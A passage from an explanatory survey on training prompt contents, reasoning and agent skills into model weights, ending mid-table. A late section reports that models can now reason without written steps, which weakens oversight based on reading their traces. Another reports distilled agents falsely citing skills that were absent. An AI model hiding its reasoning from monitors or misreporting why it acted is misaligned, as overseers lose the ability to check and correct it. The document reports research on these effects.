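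Lessons written by one model may not help another. Putting the 8-billion-parameter model's math lessons in smaller models' prompts could lower their accuracy. But training the smaller models to match the larger model when it had the lessons in its prompt raised their accuracy.

### Generating an adapter in one step

All these methods need a new training run for each prompt, which is impractical if every user brings a different document. A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs weights for another network, can avoid this. The developer trains it once on many documents, and it then turns each new document into an adapter in a single pass.

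In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork of this kind for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They used about 3.2 million passages, mostly with questions another model wrote about them. For each passage, the teacher was the model with the passage in its prompt, and the student was the model with the generated adapter. Training minimized the forward KL divergence between them and updated only the hypernetwork.

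On SQuAD, a test in which the answer is a phrase from a short passage, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Making the adapter took less than a second. In a comparison on 100 passages, ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions per passage reached 65% and took over ten minutes per passage, while the hypernetwork reached 87%. The researchers expect that ordinary distillation would overtake the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions, but would take much longer.

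The hypernetwork also seems to have learned to treat every question as being about the document. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the same questions. The model scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.211 after ordinary distillation of the sentence, but only 0.096 with an adapter the hypernetwork made from it. The researchers suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

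Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, call their approach parametric flow and their generator CLIK. Doc-to-LoRA produces the adapter for each layer separately, whereas CLIK produces all the parts together and lets them influence one another. The researchers retrained Doc-to-LoRA on their own data and model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so its scores here are not comparable with those above. The table gives average F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on six question-answering tests, and the computing resources needed for a document of 2,048 tokens.

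| | Average F1 | Time to process the document | Storage per document | Delay for each further question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 16.8 | – | – | – |
| Document in the prompt, with its processing saved | 50.4 | 182 ms | 288 MiB | 3.7 ms |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 13.6 | 282 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 427 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms |
| CLIK-B, a smaller version | 26.4 | 204 ms | 2.8 MiB | 3.3 ms |

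CLIK closed about 40% of the gap between having no document and having it in the prompt. Part of the remaining gap comes from wordiness, which F1 penalizes. On SQuAD, CLIK's answers contained 82% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 90% when the passage was in the prompt. But only 39% of the words CLIK wrote appeared in the correct answers, compared with 67% with the passage in the prompt. Wordiness also helps explain why the retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored below a model with no document.

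Using an adapter instead of a prompt mainly saves memory, because once a system has processed a document and saved the result, it answers further questions about as quickly either way. Training the CLIK generator took 39,100 processor-hours, or about 25 days on 64 graphics processors, and a developer has to spread that computing time over all the documents the generator will ever process.

CLIK-B varies only one part of the adapter from document to document and shares the rest, because the researchers had found most of the document-specific differences in that part. It needs a fourteenth of the storage and keeps most of the accuracy. Neither version can yet successfully update an existing adapter. When the researchers tried this using the adapter's previous state and the latest turn of a conversation, F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2.

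### Calculating the change from a few examples

Dherin and colleagues' theorem, which gives a change in weights that reproduces a prompt's effect on one particular input, suggests a still more direct method. In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention gathers information from earlier tokens and passes the result to a weight matrix W. Let a be that result without the prompt and a + δ the result with it. The prompt then changes the output of W by Wδ. Adding

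Δ = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W has the same effect, because Δa = Wδ. But a and δ are different for every token, so each token needs its own Δ.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one matrix M that works reasonably well for all tokens. They choose the M that minimizes

Σ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

over the tokens of a few examples. If these were single numbers, with W = 1, one token might have a = 1 and δ = 0.5, and another a = 2 and δ = 0.4. The exact changes would be 0.5 and 0.2, and the best compromise is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4) / (1² + 2²) = 0.26. This produces 0.26 where the first token needs 0.5, and 0.52 where the second needs 0.4. The compromise works better the more similar the changes that different tokens need.

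The researchers repeat this for each layer and also build in the average of δ. The method needs no gradient descent and, in most of their experiments, only ten examples. When the instruction was to add or multiply three single-digit numbers, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had 100% accuracy both with the prompt and after the change.

### What transfers well and what transfers badly

Other behaviors transferred less completely. The last column gives the model's result without the prompt, after its weights were changed or an adapter was added.

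| What the prompt supplied | Source | With the prompt | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to make toxic comments harmless (toxicity, lower is better) | Mazzawi and colleagues | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Instruction to translate French words | Mazzawi and colleagues | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Instruction to name a country's capital | Mazzawi and colleagues | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| 32 invented dictionary entries | Mazzawi and colleagues | 100% | 91% |
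| Two news items | Bhargava and colleagues | 80% | 77.5% |
| Passages about fictional people and things | Zhong and colleagues | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| Documents whose facts must be combined (HotpotQA, F1) | Zhong and colleagues | 65.2 | 28.7 |

Instructions about style and format usually transfer well, probably because a similar change helps on every input. Facts are harder to transfer because each needs its own change and must be available however the question is worded. The 32 dictionary entries seemed to transfer almost completely, but accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% when Mazzawi and colleagues reworded the questions. A test that reuses the wording of the training examples can greatly overstate how much a model has absorbed.

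The result for capitals doesn't fit this division. The model already knew the capitals, and the prompt only told it what to do, yet accuracy dropped by 31 points. The researchers used only five examples for this task, so the method may have contributed to the drop as much as the content did.

The difficulty with facts is clearer with long documents. Charakorn and colleagues tested three sets of documents of up to 32,000 tokens. On one, their adapters reached about 85% of the score with the document in the prompt, but on the other two, MultiFieldQA and QASPER, they reached only about half. Ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions did slightly better on MultiFieldQA, at 53%, and slightly worse on QASPER, at 48%, and took around seven minutes per document. When the researchers trained an adapter on the question they were about to ask, it reached 104% on MultiFieldQA and 95% on QASPER.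 An adapter can evidently hold the answer to a question known in advance, but it is hard to prepare one for all the questions that someone might ask later.

With enough questions, distillation can transfer facts well. Kujanpää and colleagues used four collections of about 200 documents each and had a model write varied questions and answers about them. Without access to the documents, the student models could match a system that searched the collection and put the relevant passages in its prompt. On HotpotQA, search remained competitive, and it worked better with a distilled model than with the original one.

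Context distillation can fail to teach rarely used parts of a prompt, because the training objective is an average over inputs. Suppose a system prompt contains a rule that matters for one input in 1,000. If the teacher and student differ by a KL divergence of 3 on that input and agree on all others, the average is only 0.003, so the rule has little effect on the training loss. Reverse KL can make this worse by penalizing the student less for missing a rare action. If the teacher would take some action 5% of the time and the student only 0.1%, forward KL is 0.15 and reverse KL is 0.05.

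Snell and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained a student to perform one of four tasks according to a number in its input, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared in training only with its own task's texts, the student performed the right task 68% of the time. But it still performed a text's usual task 61% of the time when given the wrong number, because it had learned to recognize the texts and mostly ignored the numbers. Training it on every kind of text with every number reduced the 61% to 16%, while accuracy with the right number rose slightly, to 70%.

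## From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning to direct answers

To multiply 17 by 24, a language model can write 408 straight away, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Researchers call such written steps a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*. In 2022, models often wrote them only when prompted to.

Training can absorb the habit of reasoning in writing, so that the model works through the steps without a prompt. It can also absorb the result of the reasoning, so that the model answers 408 without writing any steps. The second change removes the written reasoning as well as the developer's prompt, so the network's layers have to do the computation that the model previously did in writing.

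### What written steps contribute

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" to questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Earlier that year, Wei, Wang and colleagues had shown large gains from putting worked examples in the prompt. Neither method changed the model's weights, so the ability was already there. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trace this ability to the many reasoning steps in the human writing that models train on.

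A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Llama 2 70B, the model Yu and colleagues used, has 80, so the calculation for a one-token answer has to fit into 80 consecutive layers. If the model writes 270 tokens first, it can read each one back, and the calculation can pass through the layers 270 times. The text also stores intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to keep track of 340 inside its layers while it works out 68.

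### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

Board games provided a clear earlier case of a network learning from its own slower search. A program can pick a move directly from a network's output, or it can search through possible continuations first. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called the network the apprentice and the search the expert. The apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves, then guides the expert's search and improves it. They named this loop *expert iteration* and used it to play the board game Hex.

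Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used the same kind of loop for AlphaGo Zero. In each position, the network gives every move a probability p and estimates the outcome of the game, v. The program then runs 1,600 simulated continuations, mostly through moves that the network favors or that have turned out well so far. The share of simulations that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than p. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. Then π is 25%, 70% and 5%. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training minimizes

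(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a),

where z is the game's actual result. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so it does the same job as forward KL divergence in context distillation. The next search starts with B as the favorite and can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

The network absorbed much of this search. Without search, the strongest version had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same network had a rating of 5,185. That is a lead of 2,130 points, and a lead of just 200 corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning. Search remained useful because it always started from the latest network.

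AlphaGo Zero used selection as well as copying. A new network generated training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this contest and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so most of the improvement seems to have come from copying.

### STaR and the filter on right answers

In many reasoning problems a program can check the final answer, even if it can't judge the steps. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop on that check in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner:

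1. A prompt with a few worked examples leads the model to write steps and an answer for each training problem.
2. A program keeps the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer as a hint, and the model writes steps that lead to it. The program keeps these traces but removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on all the traces they kept and repeat the loop with the improved model.

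The third step resembles context distillation, because the model learns to write without the hint what it first wrote with it.

The researchers started each round of fine-tuning from the original weights to avoid overfitting, so only the text of the previous model's reasoning carried over to the next round.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 72.5% after STaR. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone gave 60.0%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions, so a model that solves very few problems has little to learn from.

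The check also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on 12% of all questions, so the program keeps traces for 52%, and almost a quarter of those are lucky guesses. This is less of a problem for math questions with open-ended answers, where lucky guesses are rare.

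STaR corresponds to the earlier reinforcement learning formula, (r − b)∇log p(attempt), with a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a baseline b of 0. So only successful attempts change the weights, unlike in full reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the copying of traces

In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek began with a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, but not the content of the reasoning. The model made a group of attempts at each question, and each attempt's weight in training was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn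 0, the average is 0.25, and the successes get a weight of +1.73 and the failures −0.58.

Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model, called R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. During training, the model wrote longer and longer traces and began to check and revise its own work, which the prompt had not told it to do. So the prompt supplied the basic form of the behavior, and reinforcement learning developed much of the rest.

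R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable traces and applied reinforcement learning. It then collected about 600,000 correct traces from the resulting model and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It trained the original base model on this combined data, then applied another round of reinforcement learning. As in STaR, the retrained model learned from text generated by the earlier model rather than starting from that model's weights.

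DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller models from other companies. It then compared fine-tuning a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights on R1's outputs to training the same model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
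| Qwen 32B after training on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Copying did better on all four tests, but the comparison leaves out the training needed to produce R1, which has about 20 times as many weights. Reinforcement learning had to produce R1's reasoning before another model could copy it. The two methods also work together, and DeepSeek expected further gains from applying reinforcement learning to the models trained by copying.

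One explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning can only select from what a model already produces. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning does not add new reasoning to a small model's repertoire, while traces from a stronger teacher can introduce new elements for later reinforcement learning to explore. If so, the small model resembles Bateman's inbred flies, which had too little variation for selection to work on, and the teacher's traces supply the missing variation.

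It is less clear how much a student learns from traces and how much the traces bring out abilities it already has. The earlier projects LIMO and s1 found that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could greatly improve mathematical reasoning, which would be surprising if the student had to learn to reason from scratch. Li and colleagues trained students on between 1,000 and 500,000 of R1's traces and found that more examples kept helping, even when picked at random. Each example helped most when its question was difficult and called for several reasoning strategies. Both findings may be right, because Li and colleagues' questions covered many subjects, while the smaller collections concentrated on mathematics and coding.

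Li and colleagues also trained students on a mixture of full traces and final answers. In one version, they included the full trace only for questions on which R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, using disagreement as a rough sign of difficulty. An instruction could then make the student think carefully or answer directly, and when neither was forced, the student could adjust to the question. This gave better accuracy for a given amount of writing. In 2022 models needed a prompt to reason in writing, but once a model has been trained to do so, a prompt that turns the reasoning off may be more useful.

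### Training a model to leave out the steps

Yu and colleagues tried to absorb the result of reasoning instead. Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. In their paper, System 2 is any method that makes a model write intermediate text before its answer. They tested four:

- *Rephrase and Respond* has the model restate a question in more detail, then answer the restated version.
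- *System 2 Attention* has it rewrite the input first, to remove irrelevant or misleading material.
- *Branch-Solve-Merge* is for judging which of two answers is better. The model lists criteria, scores the answers on each one separately and averages the scores.
- *Chain of thought* has it reason step by step.

The chat version of Llama 2 70B answered unlabeled questions with each method. The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they kept only the model's consistent answers. For short answers, they kept the one that the model gave in a majority of repeated attempts. For judgments between two responses, they kept the verdict only if the same response won when the order was reversed. They then removed the intermediate text and fine-tuned the same model to go directly from question to answer.

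The table gives accuracy, except in the judging row, which gives agreement with human judges. Token counts are averages per question.

| Method and task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Direct answer after distillation | Tokens with intermediate text | Tokens after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
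| Rephrase and Respond, tracking a coin through flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging answers (OASST2) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

Much of the gain in the first row, which looks like the greatest success, had nothing to do with intermediate text. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%. When they trained it on the Rephrase and Respond answers without the filter, it reached 87.5%. The model evidently needed training on the task, and majority voting made the training answers better than a typical single attempt.

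The coin task gives better evidence of a transfer. Training on filtered direct answers left accuracy at 54.5%, so the improvement to 75.7% depended on the intermediate text. But telling the original model that "flip" means "reverse" and asking for a yes or no raised its accuracy to 66.8%, about half of that gain. Much of the benefit of rephrasing came from a clearer reading of the question, which one change in the weights can provide for every coin problem.

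The judging result has the largest practical benefit because the student used four tokens instead of more than 2,000. The student also changed its verdict less often than its teacher when the two answers swapped places (12.2% of cases compared with 30.4%), because the filter had removed the training examples in which order changed the verdict.

Training a model to skip the chain of thought and answer directly failed on GSM8K. After training on 7,461 questions and answers, the model did no better than the original did with eight sample answers in its prompt. Only 56.8% of the training answers were right, but errors alone probably don't explain the failure. Zelikman and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-J on correct GSM8K answers without steps, and it reached only 5.8%, though GPT-J is a much smaller model. A more likely reason is that every math problem needs its own calculation. Training on the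 answer "408" does not show a model that it needed to find 340 and 68 first, and there may be no shortcut that works for the next problem.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

A developer can make this easier by removing the steps gradually. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write full solutions, then gradually removed steps from the start of the solutions in the training data. For 17 × 24, a model would first learn to write 340, 68 and 408, then 68 and 408, and finally only 408. At each stage, the model has to do only a little more of the calculation in its layers, and the remaining text still shows where the calculation should lead.

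GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million weights, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-weight Mistral model trained this way reached 51% without writing out steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out its steps.

The order of training matters, and Yu and colleagues failed partly because of their method. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms benefited from a similar arrangement, because selection could favour partial solutions. In gradual removal, however, the researchers designed the intermediate stages by hand, and training copied a known solution instead of searching for one. Gradual removal also takes more work, since it needs written solutions and many stages of training. The gap between 51% and 68% shows that part of the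 benefit still depended on writing out the reasoning.

Fast answers do not always mean that weights have absorbed the reasoning. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had language models write small control programs for 27 simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole. The language model proposed changes, and the system kept a new version only if it scored higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204 and the best set of final programs averaged 0.728, compared with 0.656 for neural networks trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. The language model's weights never changed. All the reasoning took place before the final programs ran, and its result is stored in their code, which runs without the model.

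### Direct answers that come from pretraining

By late 2026, some models could solve much harder problems without written steps than earlier models could. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the trends found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for mathematics. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the tests could solve only problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes.

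The grade-school problems that defeated Yu and colleagues' student are far easier than that. But the newer ability doesn't seem to come from a better version of their method. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, link it to *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They measured how well a model does this by its *perplexity*,

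exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenₜ)),

where p(tokenₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them 50% has a perplexity of 2. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps.

A post on the forum LessWrong, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collects further evidence for the same relationship. The relationship is a correlation and doesn't identify the mechanism. Developers lower perplexity by using larger networks, more data and better data, and any of these might be what helps a model calculate internally.

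Some changes to a model's design also help, according to the OpenAI study. One candidate is the *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times for each token. A model that runs 80 layers four times has 320 consecutive stages of calculation before it has to write anything. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a design of this kind. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no consistent difference in how much their traces revealed. This doesn't conflict with the OpenAI result, which concerns how much a model can do without a trace.

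As models need fewer written steps, people who oversee them by reading those steps will have less information. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening.

Models still use written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that some traces in AISI's tests ran to tens of thousands of words. A model can answer a 40-minute problem directly and still write at length on a harder one. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by itself, but search still made it stronger.

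The two routes to direct answers fit the analogy with inheritance differently. Yu et al. and Deng et al. deliberately trained models to produce results without the written steps they had depended on. Better pretraining can produce the same outward change without copying anything from a prompted model. The order of events then looks like assimilation, as in Simpson's example of the learned song and the inborn one, but the earlier behavior did not contribute to the later one.

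The routes may overlap, because pretraining data can include solutions that earlier models wrote. A base model could then pick up some of their reasoning from public text, even if no developer intended this. Pachocki and colleagues studied text written by models, but they linked it, along with reinforcement learning, to a different ability, controlling what a reasoning trace contains. To find out whether such text also improves direct answers, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise similar models with and without it.

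## Moving agent skills from written instructions into weights

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Many agents rely on written instructions as well as their own reasoning. An *agent skill* is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an agent loads into its context for a particular kind of task. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest public collection at about 100,000 skills.

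A skill for heating food in a simulated kitchen, for example, has two main instructions, each with a note on when to apply it. The agent should pick up the exact object named in the task before it uses the microwave. Once it reaches the microwave, it should open the door, put the object in and heat it.

Some systems put the relevant skills into the prompt at every step. In others, the agent calls a tool that loads a skill's full text. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.35 million recorded sessions and found that the agent loaded a skill and then carried on working in only 3.2% of them. Many of the other sessions probably didn't need a skill, but a skill can't help if the agent doesn't load it. Training the skill's contents into the weights would make them available in every session.

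### How SKILL0 withdraws skills

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, used reinforcement learning to move skills into weights. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game with six kinds of household task, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They trained with GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, the researchers sort a set of test tasks by the skill file that should help with them. ALFWorld has six files.
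2. Training begins with all six files in the model's context.
3. Every 10 training steps, a program tests the model on each file's tasks with skills and without them. The file's helpfulness is the success rate with skills minus the success rate without.
4. The program drops every file with a helpfulness of zero or less, ranks the others and keeps the best ones, up to a budget.
5. The budget shrinks in stages. With N files and S stages, it is N(S − s)/(S − 1) in stage s, rounded up. Six files and three stages give budgets of 6, 3 and 0, so the model spends the last stage without skills.

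During training, the skills' helpfulness first rose and then fell. The model made little use of them at first, then learned to follow them, and later needed them less.

The researchers tried other schedules on a model with 3 billion weights. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld in percent.

| Skill files allowed in each stage | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
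| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 6, 3, 0, with files picked at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |

The model that kept its skills throughout training did worse without them than the model that never had any. Its success on heating tasks fell from 95.2% to 25.8% when the researchers removed the skills. While skills stay in the context, training doesn't reward the model for learning to work without them, just as selection put little pressure on Hinton and Nowlan's organisms to evolve the last few settings when they could easily learn them. Once the skills are removed during training, an attempt that depends on them fails and earns no reward.

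The five-stage schedule's result is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues argue that withdrawing skills gradually keeps training stable, but this schedule withdrew fewer files at a time and ended almost 17 points lower. Its stages were also shorter, which may have given the model too little time to adjust.

### How much SKILL0 gained

| Method | ALFWorld, 3B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | Tokens per step, 3B model |
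|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 79.9% | 81.8% | 1,020 |
| AgentOCR, without skills | 78.2% | 81.2% | 380 |
| SkillRL, with skills kept in context | 82.4% | 89.9% | 2,210 |
| SKILL0, tested without skills | 87.9% | 89.8% | 380 |

The closest comparison is with AgentOCR, which SKILL0 extends. At 3 billion weights, SKILL0 beat it by almost 10 points. SKILL0 also beat SkillRL at that size, but the comparison used a reduced version of SkillRL, without its initial fine-tuning or its updates to the skills. At 7 billion weights, SKILL0 tied with SkillRL, which is still useful because SKILL0 no longer needs the skill text.

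SKILL0's low token count comes largely from compressing the agent's history into an image, which takes fewer tokens than the text would, rather than from removing the skills. AgentOCR also compresses the history this way and uses just as few tokens. The effect of removing the skills is clearer in a test on WebShop, a simulated online store, where the 3B SKILL0 model used about 940 tokens per step with skills in its context and 490 without them.

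Across seven question-answering tests, SKILL0 averaged 6.6 points higher than AgentOCR at 3B and 4.3 points higher at 7B. Almost all of this lead came from one test, Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scored 63.7% at 3B and AgentOCR scored 24.0%. On the other six, SKILL0 was about 1 point ahead at 3B and level at 7B, and GRPO without skills did better than both.

SKILL0 did less well in later reruns. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9% for SKILL0 on ALFWorld with a 7B model. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted SKILL0 to a newer 4B model, which reached 81.0% after 19.1 hours of training, while GRPO without skills brought the same model to 92.0% in 5.7 hours. SKILL0's advantage over plain reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the model and the training setup.

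### Rewarding success without the skill

SKILL0 uses the comparison between attempts with and without skills only to decide which files to keep. At any point in training, all attempts at a task have the same prompt, so the weight updates can't favor successes that didn't need a skill. Lin and colleagues' method, SKILLC, attempts the same task both with and without the skill and gives more credit for succeeding without it.

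Suppose a model makes four attempts with a skill and succeeds three times, then makes four without it and succeeds once. The average over all eight is 0.5, and GRPO gives every success a weight of +1. SKILLC also compares each attempt only with others made under the same condition, which gives +0.58 to a success with the skill and +1.73 to the rarer success without it. It then subtracts the gap between the two success rates, here 0.5, from the first figure and adds it to the second. It multiplies the results by 0.4 and adds them to GRPO's weights. With the correction at full strength, a success with the skill ends up at +1.03 and one without it at +1.89, but the correction disappears as the gap closes.

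SKILLC reached 90.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.9% for SKILL0. Without the paired attempts it reached 87.3%, so pairing accounts for much of the improvement. The gains were largest on tasks where SKILL0 had done poorly. On simple pick-and-place tasks, where SKILL0 had scored 100%, SKILLC scored 88.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal, since the gap between paired attempts is mostly noise when a model nearly always succeeds with or without the skill, and the program may then withdraw the skill too early.

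The results also include GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skills. Like GRPO, it compares whole attempts, but it also compares different actions taken from the same situation. GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, slightly more than SKILLC, and 72.8% on WebShop, slightly less than SKILLC's 74.0%. So far, using skills better has improved on GRPO by about as much as assigning credit better without skills.

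*SkillScaffold* (2026) addresses when to add a skill. The model first attempts a task without skills, and the system adds them mainly if all those attempts fail. Success in the following attempts was 21.1 points higher on such tasks, 5.4 points higher where the first attempts had mixed results, and 2.3 points lower where they had all succeeded. The researchers later retested the model without skills on training tasks where skills had helped early on. Success had risen on all four benchmarks, by 16.6 to 65.0 points, though the rise on WebShop could have been due to chance. Further training might have produced some of this improvement even without skills.

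### Skills from the model's own successes

SKILL0 and SKILLC start with a ready-made set of skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, had the model write its own. Training has three phases:

1. The model trains with GiGPO, without skills, until it has collected enough successful attempts.
2. The model summarizes its successes as short skills, each with a strategy and a condition for using it. It then attempts tasks with and without them, and the system keeps the skills that help.
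3. The system trains the model to take the same actions without skills in its context. It copies only from tasks where attempts with skills did better on average, and gives more weight to actions that contributed more to success.

The third phase is a filtered form of context distillation. It trains only on the actions and leaves out the reasoning the model wrote before them. The researchers tested each phase on WebShop with a 7B model.

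| Version | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| GiGPO, no skills at any time | 72.8% |
| SIRI after two phases, skills in context | 80.5% |
| SIRI after two phases, skills removed | 71.9% |
| SIRI after all three phases, no skills | 81.3% |
| SIRI without the first phase, no skills | 71.1% |

After two phases, the skills helped only while they were in the context, and without them the model did no better than GiGPO. The third phase moved that benefit into the weights. The last row suggests that the model has to become fairly competent before the skills it writes are worth training into its weights. When a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the skills instead, performance improved faster at first, but the final results were similar.

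SIRI raised GiGPO's score on ALFWorld only slightly, from 90.8% to 93.0%, but raised its score on WebShop by 8.5 points. The WebShop gain is better evidence that skills can improve a strong training method.

### References to a skill that is no longer there

The simplest way to absorb a skill is context distillation on recordings of successful attempts, with the skill's instructions deleted. Liu, He and colleagues found that the recorded reasoning often still mentions the skill, so the model learns to cite instructions that aren't in its context. One trained model began a household task with "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp", although it had been given no skills.

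The researchers tested models with 4 and 9 billion weights on ALFWorld, WebShop and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Between 18% and 75% of the successful recordings contained references that made no sense once the written skill was removed. After all their weights were fine-tuned on these recordings, the models made such references in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Asking the model not to mention the skill during recording raised the share of recordings with these references from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, partly because the model now mentioned the request itself.

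These references did not stop the models from completing tasks, but they make a model harder to check because it gives a false account of why it acted. A model that recalls absent rules might also follow them when its actual instructions differ.

To fix this, the researchers trained a small classifier to find the offending sentences, which they then leave out of the training objective. The classifier uses the model's internal representation of each sentence and a measure of how much more likely the sentence is when the skill is present. The likelihood measure isn't enough by itself, because a skill also makes sensible plans more likely. The model still reads the marked sentences in the recordings, but training no longer rewards it for writing them.

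This reduced the share of test runs with false references by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no significant change in task success. For the 4B model on WebShop, the share fell from 46.0% to 3.4%, though training skipped only 1.2% of the tokens. When the researchers skipped a similar number of random sentences instead, the share was 49.4%, so the improvement depended on which sentences were skipped.

After 60 further rounds of reinforcement learning on task success, the uncorrected models still made between 69% and 86% as many false references as before. This resembles the hitch-hiking in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where useless genes spread along with useful ones. The models learned to make these references along with a useful strategy, and because the references don't affect success, rewarding success does little to remove them.

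To see what the skills themselves contribute, the researchers in the same study fine-tuned the 4B model on 773 successful ALFWorld attempts made without a skill, and separately on 773 made with one. They then tested all the models without skills.

| Training data | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
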